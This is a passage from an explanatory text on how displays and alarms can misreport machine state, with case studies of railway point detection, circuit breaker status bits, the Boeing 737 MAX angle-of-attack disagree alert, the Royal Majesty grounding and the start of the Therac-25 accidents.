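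The drawback is low precision, because over the 5 feet that matter in normal running, the pressure would change by only about 1.2 psi, a small part of the gauges' wide range. A refinery might reasonably want both the displacer for routine control and the pressure gauges to show when the level is outside the displacer's range.

### Rudders and railway points

On a ship, the rudder's actual angle often differs from the angle the helmsman ordered, because a hydraulic machine needs time to swing the rudder against the water. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), chapter II-1, regulation 29, allows the main steering gear up to 28 seconds to move the rudder from 35 degrees on one side to 30 degrees on the other with the ship at full speed. If the gear is power-operated, the regulation also requires a rudder angle indicator on the bridge that is independent of the steering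 control system.

The rudder indicator should be independent of the control system so that it can reveal an error in that system's own position sensor. The system compares the sensor's reading with the helm order and moves the rudder until the two agree. Suppose the sensor slips by 10 degrees on its mounting. When the helmsman orders the rudder amidships, the system moves it until the sensor reads zero, which leaves the rudder 10 degrees off. An indicator wired to the same sensor would also read zero, matching the order, while one with its own transmitter on the rudder stock, the shaft that turns the rudder, would read 10 degrees.

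Sensing the rudder angle directly requires a second transmitter with its own cabling and a linkage that can itself slip, so the crew has to check the equipment. Chapter V of SOLAS requires a steering gear test within 12 hours before departure, including the rudder angle indicators and an inspection of the linkage. If the rudder blade came off its stock, as a valve's disk can come off its stem, even an accurate indicator would still show a plausible angle.

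Railways go further and use the measured state to control signals. *Points* are the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. A motor moves them, and separate detection rods connect them to electrical contacts. The contacts complete a circuit only if one movable rail is tight against the fixed rail beside it, the other is clear of its fixed rail, and the lock is engaged. The interlocking, the safety logic that controls points and signals, compares the detected position with the commanded one and keeps the signal at stop if they don't match.

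On many signallers' displays, the symbol for the points flashes until the detected position matches the command. It flashes for a few seconds whenever the points move. If the flashing continues, the points may have stuck, or the detection may have failed.

Railway point detection needs a live circuit to show that the points are set, so a broken wire gives the same indication as points that haven't closed. On the DC-10, by contrast, a dark light meant that the door was secure, so a dead bulb would have indicated a secure door too.

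This caution causes delays, because ice, dirt or a contact slightly out of adjustment can stop trains even when the points are lying correctly. Someone then has to go to the track, look at the points and perhaps clamp them before trains can pass. Maintainers also have to test the detection with gauges, because a setting that tolerates too wide a gap is dangerous and one that tolerates too little causes constant false failures.

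### Two bits for a circuit breaker

A single switch can signal only two states, so an indicator that depends on one has to show "open" or "closed" even when the equipment is halfway or the switch has broken. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in electrical substations, uses two bits for the position of a circuit breaker, a heavy switch that disconnects a power line. Typically, one auxiliary contact closes when the breaker is open and another closes when the breaker is closed.

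| Contact for "open" | Contact for "closed" | Status | Possible cause if it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Open | The normal open position |
| Off | On | Closed | The normal closed position |
| Off | Off | Intermediate | A breaker stuck partway, or a lost wire or power supply |
| On | On | Faulty | A jammed contact or a short circuit |

Suppose the contact for "closed" jams on. While the breaker is closed, the status is correct and nobody notices the fault. When the breaker opens, the contact for "open" also turns on, and the status changes to faulty. A display that relied on the jammed contact alone would still have shown the breaker as closed. If the same contact jams off, the fault appears the next time the breaker closes, because the status stays at intermediate.

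The standard also keeps the command separate from the status, so a control screen can show both. The position carries a quality flag that marks it as possibly invalid or old.

The scheme uses twice as many contacts and inputs, and somebody has to decide how each screen will show the two extra states. Letting the symbol keep its last colour during an intermediate status would be a mistake, because that discards the information the second contact provides. The code also can't catch a fault that affects both contacts consistently. The contacts usually share a linkage to the breaker's operating mechanism, and if it breaks, both can stay where they were and give a valid but false position. A current reading helps, since current through a supposedly open breaker is strong evidence that it isn't open. The absence of current is weaker evidence that the breaker is open, because a closed breaker may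 have no load.

### When to sound an alarm

Operators can't compare every valve's command with its measured position, so many plants use a *discrepancy alarm*, which sounds when the two conflict. Liptak recommended limit switches and discrepancy alarms for all automatic valves in a nuclear plant. Taken literally, though, his rule would set off an alarm every time a working valve moved, because a valve takes time to reach its commanded position.

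The usual answer is a delay a little longer than the valve's travel time. Take a motor-driven valve that needs 12 seconds to open, with a delay of 15 seconds:

1. At 10:00:00 the controller sends the command to open. The command and the position now disagree, and the timer starts.
2. At 10:00:01 the valve leaves its seat and the "shut" switch releases. The display shows "opening".
3. At 10:00:12 the valve reaches the "open" switch. The command and the position agree, so the timer resets and no alarm sounds.
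4. If the valve sticks on the way, the "open" switch stays off and the alarm sounds at 10:00:15.

The operator learns of a stuck valve 15 seconds after the command, which may be too slow for some valves and generous for others, so a plant needs more than one setting. A valve that moves without a command needs a much shorter delay, since there is no travel to wait for. The delay can also hide wear. If a valve slows from 12 seconds to 14, it still finishes within the limit, and only a record of its travel times would show the change.

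Without the delay, a plant with 300 valves that each moved ten times a day would get 3,000 needless alarms daily. The delay removes those, but not the alarms caused by faulty switches. If each valve had two switches and each switch failed once every 20 years (illustrative figures), the plant would have about 30 switch failures a year. Many would produce an alarm about a valve that was working properly. Someone has to investigate each alarm, and operators who keep finding bad switches may start to assume that the next alarm is also due to a bad switch.

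Liptak wanted the Three Mile Island block valve to close automatically if the relief valve didn't shut when signaled. With that design, one jammed switch could close the block valve needlessly. That would do little harm at this valve, but the same logic could be dangerous elsewhere.

### Checking the indicator against the valve

None of these designs removes the need to inspect the equipment in person. The nuclear code requires remote valve indicators to be checked every two years, which also helps justify relying on them between checks. Staff at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been using control-room lights to verify that emergency cooling valves were in position. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications (BWR) Section 4.5.1* (1986) accepted this practice because a search of event reports had found too few false indications to justify requiring local checks every time,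 and the two-yearly inspection was meant to detect faulty lights.

Event reports include only the false lights that somebody noticed, so the search may have understated how common the problem was. If indicators are checked every two years and one fails silently at a random time between checks, it gives false readings for a year on average before anyone finds it. If 1% of indicators fail this way each year, about 1% are false at any given moment, or three in a plant with 300 valves. Yearly checks would halve that number but double the inspection work, some of which is in radioactive areas.

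The Department of Energy cautioned in *Verifying Valve Position* (1993) that the mechanical indicator on a valve can be wrong after maintenance, or even after a period of normal use. It advised staff to verify the valve's position physically and to use the local indicator as confirmation. An inspector who only compares the control-room light with a loose pointer on the valve could find that they match when both are wrong.

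Every six months, technicians at Texas City tested one of the failed alarms, a float-triggered high-level alarm on the drum that collected liquid from the relief valves. They commonly pushed the float up with a metal rod, and the alarm sounded. But the float had a hole in it, probably from before the accident, and had filled with fluid. The manufacturer's test, which raised the liquid level in the float's chamber, would have shown that the float no longer floated.

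## Comparing two sensors and proving that the warning works: the Boeing 737 MAX

A second sensor can expose a fault in the first if something compares the two and tells people when they differ. The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors measuring the same angle and a standard *disagree alert*, which warns that two readings don't match. But on about 80% of the aircraft, the alert could not appear. Two aircraft without a working alert crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after one sensor gave false readings, killing all 346 people on board.

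### Two vanes and MCAS

An airliner's *angle of attack* is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. Raising the angle adds lift up to a point. Beyond that point the air can't flow smoothly over the wings and they lose lift, which pilots call a stall.

The 737 MAX measures its angle of attack with two vanes, one on each side of the nose, that swing to line up with the passing air. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, each vane turns two electrical position sensors. One feeds a computer that warns of stalls, and the other feeds the unit that uses the angle to calculate airspeed and altitude for the pilot on that side. One bad vane can therefore set off a false stall warning and make the same pilot's airspeed and altitude readings wrong.

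The computers monitor each vane's circuits and reject the signal if they find an electrical fault. A misaligned vane passes that check because its signal is electrically normal. Only a comparison with another source can show that the angle is wrong.

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like the older 737 NG at high angles of attack. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It took the angle from one vane without checking the other. In both accidents, it used the left vane, whose reading was wrong.

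Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but it started again about five seconds after they let go if the measured angle was still high. Pulling back on the control column would normally stop a stabilizer that was pushing the nose down. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that this cutoff didn't work while MCAS was active, because Boeing had designed MCAS to act when the pilot was pulling back. To stop MCAS for good, the crew had to cut power to the stabilizer motor with a switch between the seats.

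### How the alert came to depend on an optional dial

Boeing added the AOA DISAGREE message to the 737 NG in 2006 at a customer's request. The message appears on both pilots' main displays when the vanes have differed by at least 10° for 10 continuous seconds, so a steady 9° error in one vane would never trigger it. The 10-second delay screens out brief differences, like the delay on a valve's discrepancy alarm. The software shows the message only in flight because the vanes are unreliable when the aircraft is stationary.

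Boeing also sold an optional dial that displayed the angle itself. Fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the first crash had the dial, but the alert should have worked on all the aircraft.

A supplier, Rockwell Collins (now Collins Aerospace), wrote the software. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how the two features became linked. In January 2014, Boeing and Collins concluded in a joint review that the alert should depend on the dial. That June, Collins noticed that the written requirements didn't settle the question and asked Boeing to clarify. Boeing answered in November that the alert should not depend on the dial, and the versions Collins delivered in early 2015 followed that instruction.

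The link came back through the repair of another fault. In May 2015, Boeing reported that the alert could appear together with the *fail flag*, which marks the angle data as invalid. A comparison with invalid data means nothing, so the alert should have stayed off. In July, Collins changed the software to check that the dial was on the screen before showing the alert. In effect, the rule changed from

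*show the alert if, in flight, the vanes have differed by 10° for 10 seconds*

to

*show the alert if, in flight, the vanes have differed by 10° for 10 seconds and the dial is on the screen.*

Presumably the dial disappeared when its data were invalid, so its presence indicated that they were valid. On an aircraft without the dial, the extra condition was never true. Boeing re-tested the software, confirmed that the fail-flag problem was gone, and closed the report on July 29, 2015. Nobody at Boeing seems to have noticed the side effect for another two years.

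### From discovery to disclosure

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | Boeing finds in tests that the alert works only with the dial, three months after airlines began flying the MAX |
| September 2017 | A Boeing certification document records the decision to defer the fix |
| November 7, 2017 | Boeing confirms to Collins that the fix will wait for the 737 MAX 10, then due in 2020 |
| August 16, 2018 | Boeing's manual for Lion Air still describes a working alert |
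| October 29, 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes. About 200 aircraft without a working alert are in service |
| November 6, 2018 | Boeing tells pilots in a bulletin that the alert appears only "if the AOA indicator option is installed" |
| February 25, 2019 | The FAA certifies corrected software |
| March 10, 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes |

Boeing concluded in a 2017 internal review that the missing alert didn't affect safety. An employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to the delay, but Boeing didn't brief the FAA itself until after the Lion Air crash. In October 2017, another employee wrote that pilots needed a bulletin "to let them know what they may be missing". A colleague preferred to send airlines a routine notice, since the crew had no procedure to follow for an alert that didn't work. Boeing drafted the notice but never sent it. When a member of Congress asked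 in 2019 why it hadn't been sent, the chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division said he wasn't sure.

Once Boeing decided to hurry, the correction took about three and a half months from revised requirements to certification. Boeing could have told pilots and airlines about the missing alert without changing the software. Deferring a software change to the next planned update is common and can be sensible, because every change can introduce new faults, as the July 2015 change showed.

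### When the alert would have appeared

On several flights before the Lion Air accident, the airspeed and altitude disappeared from the captain's display. On October 28, 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one that read 21° off. Their installation test didn't reveal the error. The aircraft flew to Jakarta that night and crashed after takeoff the next morning.

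The table combines the flight recorder data that KNKT published, in local time, with a calculation of when the alert should have appeared.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:20:16 | The aircraft reaches 80 knots, with the vanes about 21° apart |
| 6:20:35 | The nose wheel lifts and the captain's stick shaker starts |
| 6:20:40 | The aircraft leaves the ground (earliest time for the alert) |
| 6:20:44 | The first officer reports that the airspeeds disagree (164 and 173 knots) |
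| 6:20:50 | Latest time for the alert |
| 6:21:12 | The first officer reports that the altitudes disagree (340 and 570 feet) |
| 6:22:33 | The flaps are fully up and MCAS pushes the nose down for the first time |
| 6:22:48 | The left vane reads 18° and the right vane −3° |
| 6:31:54 | The flight recorder stops |

The alert would have appeared at lift-off if the software counts the 10 seconds while the aircraft is still on the runway, or 10 seconds later if it starts counting in the air. Either way, the crew would have had it at least 103 seconds before MCAS first acted, and it would have stayed on for the remaining 11 minutes.

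On the Ethiopian flight, both vanes read normally until after takeoff. They began to diverge at 8:38:44 local time, according to Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), reproduces the Ethiopian investigators' summary of the readings. The left vane dipped to 11.1°, then rose to 35.7° while the right one showed 14.94°, a difference of almost 21°. In the next three-quarters of a second, the left reading jumped to 74.5° while the right stayed at or below 15.3°, a difference of 59°. The readings were still 49° apart near the end of the flight.

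The difference passed 10° within moments and stayed above that. The alert would have appeared within a few seconds of 8:38:55, roughly a minute before MCAS first acted. The Ethiopian authorities blamed the vane's failure on its heating, according to the trade site AirInsight, while the NTSB found that the vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird. The alert would respond to any large and lasting disagreement between the sensors, whatever the cause.

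### What the crews did see

Both crews had plenty of other signs of trouble:

- The captain's *stick shaker*, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started around takeoff and ran for most of the flight.
- An IAS DISAGREE message appeared, which means that the two indicated airspeeds have differed by more than 5 knots for more than 5 seconds.
- An ALT DISAGREE message appeared, which means that the two altitudes have differed by more than 200 feet for more than 5 seconds.

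The Lion Air crew also saw a light indicating a pressure difference in the system that gives the controls their feel, and heard a spoken warning of low airspeed. At one point, the "too slow" and "too fast" markings met on the captain's airspeed scale, so it showed no safe speed. The first officer's scale had no low-speed marking at that moment. On the Ethiopian flight, a general caution light came on soon after takeoff, and an overspeed warning sounded later.

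None of these directly identified the vane. Each disagree message meant that the left and right sides differed, and the crew had to work out which side was wrong. Barshi and colleagues trace this to the 737's 1960s design, which gives each pilot a separate set of sensors and computers. They argue that the crews' confusion began well before MCAS acted.

### Would the alert have mattered?

Boeing argued that the missing alert didn't affect safety. Pilots fly by airspeed, altitude, attitude and engine thrust, and the checklist for AOA DISAGREE gave them no action to take. The checklist only warned that the displayed airspeed and altitude might be wrong, which the other two messages already did. A Boeing safety board reached the same conclusion in December 2018, and an FAA review board found in February 2019 that the missing alert "did not represent an unsafe condition".

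In *US House Transportation Committee Preliminary Report into Boeing 737 MAX*, a post to a specialist mailing list, the safety engineer Ladkin (2020) gave a reason, from the pilot's side, for treating the alert as non-essential. When the airspeeds disagree, the crew should follow the unreliable-airspeed procedure, whatever the cause. They set a known pitch and engine power, which produces a known speed even if no instrument shows it correctly, and they can diagnose the vane later. Ladkin thought this was a good defence for the 737 NG, but not for the MAX, where Boeing's hazard analysis was faulty.

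He also wrote that altitude readings generally stay accurate when a vane is faulty, because the pressure ports are separate from the vanes. The altitude messages on both flights are evidence against this. The 737 uses the vane's angle to calculate altitude, and the Lion Air pilots' altimeters differed by 350 feet at one stage. The error was small enough that the pilots could still use the altimeters to stay clear of the ground, but it gave them another warning to sort through.

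The accident flights give some support to Boeing's argument. The Lion Air first officer promptly read out the airspeed and altitude disagree messages. The captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed actions at 6:21:37, but the first officer had trouble finding the checklist and began reading it only at 6:25:17. Another message with no actions attached wouldn't have helped him find it sooner. On the Ethiopian flight, neither pilot mentioned the airspeed or altitude message, and BEA concluded that they most probably never saw either one. They could easily have missed a third message on the same displays, although only experiments with pilots could show how often crews would miss it.

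The alert could also have helped by pointing crews to the angle-of-attack data that MCAS depended on. The Lion Air crew couldn't have made that connection, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. The Ethiopian crew flew four months after Boeing's bulletin listed AOA DISAGREE among the signs of a fault that could push the nose down, but their aircraft still couldn't show the alert.

The best argument for the alert is the flight from Denpasar to Jakarta on the evening before the Lion Air accident. The crew had the same false vane readings, stick shaker and disagree messages. They also had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit who noticed the aircraft diving. The captain compared the instruments, decided that his own were wrong, and eventually cut power to the stabilizer motor, and the aircraft landed safely.

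He recorded the airspeed and altitude messages and the pressure light in the maintenance log, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutoff switch. An engineer in Jakarta followed the instructions for the recorded faults, flushing the left air-pressure system and cleaning an electrical connector. The tests passed, and the engineer released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. According to KNKT, only the maintenance tasks for AOA DISAGREE would have corrected the problem, and it listed the missing alert among the accident's contributing factors.

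The captain had reported the messages he saw, so he would probably have reported this alert too. The 737 MAX had no scheduled maintenance for its vanes, so airlines serviced them only when a crew or a computer reported a fault. The alert was the only message designed to catch a vane whose signal was valid but wrong. In its argument, Boeing focused on what a pilot needed in the next few seconds and hardly addressed what an engineer would need for maintenance overnight.

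The FAA considered the missing alert "low risk", as Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* reported, although it thought that earlier notice to airlines would have reduced confusion. But in July 2019 its acting head, Dan Elwell, told Congress that every feature in an approved design must work on every aircraft built to that design, whether or not safety requires it. Leaders of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote in 2021 that they, too, had raised the alert as a matter of accountability rather than safety.

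The FAA's rule is strict, but it has a practical purpose. Pilots and engineers learn what an aircraft can show them from its manuals. If a manufacturer can quietly decide that a documented warning doesn't matter, pilots and engineers can no longer tell which parts of the manual describe their aircraft.

### A missing warning can look like agreement

At Three Mile Island, an unlit lamp on the panel meant "shut". The disagree alert had no lamp, so when the message was missing, pilots saw the same ordinary display they would have seen if the vanes agreed. The manual described the alert as working, so they had no reason to suspect that it wasn't.

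Suppose an engineer hears that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed and, before asking anything more, puts the chance of a bad vane at 30%. Suppose also that a working alert would miss only 2% of bad vanes and never appear when the vanes agree. (All three figures are illustrative.) If the crew saw no alert, the calculation is:

*chance of a bad vane = (0.30 × 0.02) ÷ (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.9%*

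The engineer would reasonably look elsewhere. But if the alert can't appear, the crew will see no alert whether the vane is good or bad. The 0.02 becomes 1, and the chance stays at 30%. The more reliable the engineer believes the alert to be, the more misleading its absence is. KNKT doesn't suggest that the engineer in Jakarta reasoned this way, but someone using the Lion Air manual could have.

A warning that appears only when something is wrong therefore needs a test that shows it can appear. Many machines briefly light all their warning lamps at startup for this reason. An on-screen software message needs a more thorough test, because a working screen doesn't prove that the rule that triggers the message is correct. This alert also stayed off on the ground, so pilots couldn't have discovered the fault in an ordinary preflight check.

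### Later fixes and a third source

Boeing separated the alert from the dial and offered the change to airlines that already had the aircraft. It had delivered only one MAX with the corrected software when the FAA grounded the fleet on March 13, 2019. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, provided each aircraft had corrected display software and passed a test of its angle-of-attack sensors.

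Boeing also changed MCAS. After KNKT published its report, the company said that MCAS would turn on only if both vanes agreed, would act only once in response to a false angle, and would never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. If the vanes disagree, the new version withholds the action, much as a railway interlocking does, so nobody has to work out first which vane is wrong. This suits MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it, but a function that has to keep running needs some way to choose between the two readings.

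A third source of angle-of-attack data can help with that choice. European regulators wanted one for the MAX, and the US Congress required it by law in December 2022. The law let the FAA certify the last two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, without a more modern crew-alerting system that an earlier law would have required. In exchange, every MAX must have an enhanced angle-of-attack system that calculates the angle from other data, and a way for the crew to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The requirement applies to new aircraft one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and to aircraft already in service three years after.

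The FAA had not certified the MAX 10 by the end of 2025. Boeing expected at that time to receive approval in 2026, which would put the retrofit deadline in 2029, about 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

The principle behind a calculated angle is simple. With the wings level and the air steady:

*angle of attack ≈ pitch angle − climb angle*

The pitch angle is how far the nose points above the horizon, which gyroscopes can measure without the vanes. The climb angle can be calculated from the vertical and forward speeds. At 6:23:04, the Lion Air aircraft had its nose 3° up and was climbing at about 1,500 feet a minute. Radar had just measured its ground speed at 322 knots, or about 32,600 feet a minute. That gives a climb angle of about 2.6°, and subtracting it from the pitch angle gives an angle of attack of about 0.4°.

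Sixteen seconds earlier, the left vane had read 18° and the right one −3°. The calculated 0.4° is rough, because the aircraft was turning and its climb rate was changing, but it is far closer to the right vane's reading. This suggests that even a crude third source could have identified the left vane as the faulty one.

A calculated angle also has an advantage over a third vane because vanes can fail together. In 2008, two of the three vanes on an Airbus A320 froze at almost the same angle before the aircraft crashed near Perpignan, France. Comparing those two would have shown agreement. Gyroscopes can fail too, but they are unlikely to fail at the same time and in the same way as a frozen vane.

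### Testing the warning in every configuration

A short test would have revealed the fault in the 2015 software. The table shows what the software would do in flight after the July change, with and without the dial.

| Test | Correct result | With the dial | Without the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vanes valid and equal | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| One vane's data invalid | No alert | No alert | No alert |
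| Both vanes valid and 21° apart for 15 seconds | Alert | Alert | No alert (false) |

Five of the six results are correct. The July re-test checked for an alert that appeared when it shouldn't (the second row), and the new software passes in both configurations. Software that never showed the alert would also pass. The only test that reveals the fault is one in which the sensors disagree on an aircraft without the dial, the configuration most customers bought.

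For any warning that compares two sources, a test could go like this:

1. List the options that customers can order, and mark those that share a screen, a data source or software with the warning.
2. Set up each configuration that will leave the factory.
3. Create a disagreement larger than the limit, hold it for longer than the delay, and look for the warning on the screen that the operator will use.
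4. Try the cases in which the warning should stay off. For the 737 these include a 9° difference for a minute, a 21° difference for 8 seconds, invalid data, and an aircraft on the ground.
5. Repeat the whole set after every software change, including changes made to fix something else.
6. If a configuration fails, tell the people who already operate it and correct their manuals, even if the repair has to wait.

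Ten yes-or-no options produce 1,024 configurations, and a manufacturer can't build a test aircraft for each. But simulators can run many of the tests automatically, and testing a smaller set of configurations often covers most of the risk. Six well-chosen configurations include every combination of settings for any two of the ten options. Testing those six would have caught the 737 MAX's fault, which depended on just one option. It could still miss a fault that requires three particular settings at once.

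Where the tester creates the disagreement also matters, because feeding artificial angles into the computer tests the software and the screen but not the vane. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft came from Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair shop whose records showed satisfactory calibration. The FAA later revoked the shop's certificate, partly because it hadn't shown that it had adequate equipment and trained staff. A test using artificial signals would still have passed with that sensor installed. To catch the error, a technician would have had to hold the vane at a known angle and compare it with the angle that the computer received.

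## Marking an estimate with its source and age: the Royal Majesty and the Therac-25

The refurbished vane on the Lion Air aircraft gave a wrong angle from the day engineers installed it. Other displays are right at first but become wrong when the world changes and their source doesn't track the change. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995, the position on the bridge displays drifted 17 miles from the ship's actual position in about 33 hours. On the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, the treatment on the screen and the hardware setup stopped matching within eight seconds. In both cases, the main display looked no different after it became wrong.

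### A loose cable on the roof of the bridge

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston shortly after noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. At 10:25 p.m. the next day it ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought it was 17 nautical miles farther east, in the shipping lanes to Boston. No one was injured, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million.

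The ship got its position from a GPS receiver, whose antenna cable ran across the roof of the bridge, where people could kick or trip over it. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable came loose from its connector about 52 minutes after departure. It apparently made contact again for a few minutes, then failed for good at about 1:12 p.m.

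Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which calculates each new position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. The position was now an estimate rather than a measurement. Dead reckoning is useful, but this version did not account for wind or current pushing the ship sideways.

The receiver gave four signs of the change:

- It chirped like a wristwatch alarm for one second.
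- It showed the letters "SOL" (no satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) on a screen about three inches high, in characters much smaller than the normal status information.
- It changed a mark in the data it sent to other equipment from valid to invalid.
- It closed a switch that could have set off a horn or a flashing light, but the installer hadn't connected one.

The latitude and longitude stayed in the same place on the screen, in the same size and format. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter sent to shipping organizations two months after the grounding, adds that the receiver was on the other side of a wall, about 15 feet behind the console where the officers worked.

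The officers knew what the letters meant. They had often seen them during what they called chopping, short spells of bad reception that made the map on the radar screen jump about. They all testified that they didn't see the letters on this voyage. The crew noticed them just after the grounding, and later tests showed that the receiver displayed them properly. The NTSB suggested that the officers may have learned to pay little attention to the letters.

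### Half a mile an hour, sideways

The wind blew from the east-northeast at about 16 knots and pushed the ship toward the west-southwest. The ship was heading north-northwest, so the push came almost exactly from the side, and neither the heading nor the forward speed revealed it. If the drift was constant, then:

*position error = drift speed × time since the last satellite fix*

The ship grounded 33.2 hours after it last lost the satellite signal, so it drifted the 17 miles at an average of 0.51 knots. The NTSB estimated that such a wind could create a current of only 0.32 knots, which would account for 11 of the 17 miles. The agency noted that the wind also pushed directly on the ship's tall sides. Strong currents around the shoals may have added to the drift near the end.

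Two sightings before the grounding allow a rough check.

| Time on June 10 | Hours since last fix | Error at 0.32 knots | Error at 0.51 knots | Error from other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:20 p.m. | 30.1 | 10 miles | 15 miles | About 15 miles (a buoy) |
| 8:42 p.m. | 31.5 | 10 miles | 16 miles | 16 to 17 miles (fishing boats) |
| 10:25 p.m. | 33.2 | 11 miles | 17 miles | 17 miles (the grounding) |

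The 0.51-knot figure comes from the last row, so that row has to match. The other two rows also fit well, but both fall after the thirtieth hour, so they don't establish whether the drift was steady on the first day.

An error this large requires a fairly steady drift. If the same half-knot drift had changed direction at random every hour, most of it would have cancelled out. The typical error would have grown with the square root of the time, reaching about 0.51 × √33, or 3 miles, after 33 hours.

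The drift was hard to notice from hour to hour. Each hour, the ship moved forward 14 miles or more and sideways half a mile, like steering about 2° off course. But the error reached 200 meters in only 13 minutes, and the autopilot had an alarm set to that distance.

### The mark that the autopilot didn't read

The autopilot came from STN Atlas and the GPS receiver from Raytheon. They exchanged data in NMEA 0183, an industry-standard format for marine electronics. The format includes a *quality flag*, a mark sent with a value to show whether to trust it. In some types of message, A means the data is valid and V means it is invalid. While the Royal Majesty's receiver was dead reckoning, it marked its positions invalid.

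STN Atlas had programmed the autopilot to read the position without checking the flag. Its designers expected a GPS receiver that lost its satellites to send a blank position, stop sending, or repeat the same position. If the receiver had sent a blank position or stopped sending, the autopilot would have switched to its own dead reckoning and highlighted on every navigation screen that the position was estimated. A repeated position would have set off the autopilot's alarm. Raytheon's designers expected any equipment that used the position to check the flag.

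The standard allowed both assumptions. Most of its message types had no status field, so a blank was the usual way to report missing data. Its message for identifying a receiver's mode had no code for dead reckoning, so Raytheon's receiver identified itself as a GPS source whether or not it was using satellites. The NTSB faulted both companies' designs but more sharply criticized STN Atlas, which claimed compatibility with the standard and could have designed the autopilot to read the flags.

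As things stood, the ship would have been safer if the receiver had sent nothing. The owner later replaced the receiver with one that had no dead reckoning and blanked the position when it lost its satellites. This removed the receiver's estimate, but the autopilot could still calculate its own and label it.

The 200-meter alarm failed for a different reason. It compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. This comparison worked well when the satellite positions were jumping about. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. A rudder indicator wired to the steering system's sensor has the same weakness.

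In tests after the accident, engineers also disconnected the speed and heading inputs, and the receiver's position froze. The autopilot would have detected a frozen position, but these backup inputs had kept the position changing plausibly, so the alarm did not sound.

A comparison with Loran-C, a radio navigation system that uses stations on shore, would have worked much better. The ship had a Loran-C receiver, but the autopilot could use only one position source at a time and couldn't compare the two. Near Bermuda, the navigator expected Loran-C and GPS to agree within a mile. If Loran-C had stayed that accurate across the open sea, an alarm set to sound when the two differed by two miles would have gone off two to six hours after the cable failed, depending on the direction of the Loran-C error. That would have been at least 27 hours before the grounding.

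### Other evidence of the ship's position

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was not an independent check on the automation. When the master came to the bridge and compared the chart with the radar map, both showed the same estimate.

Several independent sources could have revealed the error.

| Source | What it could have shown | Why it didn't help |
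|---|---|---|
| Loran-C | The true position, as it did after the grounding | The officers treated it as a backup in case GPS failed |
| Radar | Nantucket, less than 10 miles away | The one radar in use had a 6-mile range setting |
| Depth sounder | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | Its alarm was still at the harbor setting of 0 meters |
| Buoys | A wrong buoy, then a missing one | One officer misidentified the first, and another falsely reported seeing the second |
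| Lookouts | Red lights on Nantucket, then blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
| Fishing boats | A large cruise ship in an unusual place | Their English radio call didn't sound urgent, and the explanation was in Portuguese |

A false display can lead people to misread good evidence, as happened with the first buoy. At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of the entrance buoy. The ship's position error was about the same distance in the same direction, so the wreck buoy appeared on the radar map where the entrance buoy should have been. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying the buoy by eye, and he took the match as confirmation.

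His testimony about Loran-C is harder to explain. He said he compared its position with the GPS position at 5 and 6 p.m. and found it about a mile to the southeast. By then it should have been about 14 miles to the west-southwest. The NTSB found no sign of a fault in the Loran-C and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The navigator did make a sound comparison at about 12:30 p.m. on the first day, when the positions agreed within a mile. The cable came loose 22 minutes later, so his check, like the GPS position, went out of date.

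The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the causes, which seems fair, since any of several ordinary checks would have saved the ship. The NTSB also found that a continuous alarm would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. This finding is more useful to a designer, because it's easier to connect an alarm than to keep three officers suspicious of a receiver that had worked for more than three years.

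### Eight seconds at a keyboard

The Therac-25 could treat shallow tissue with an electron beam or deeper tissue with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current, because the beam first had to strike a target and pass through a filter that absorbed much of its energy. A rotating turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path. If the beam was set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, the patient could get a massive overdose. Older machines had independent hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mainly on software.

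Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed six overdoses between 1985 and 1987. On March 21, 1986, a man arrived at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, for 180 rads of electron treatment (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The software failed in this order:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. The software stored her entry.
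2. One routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the magnets that bend the beam, which takes about eight seconds.
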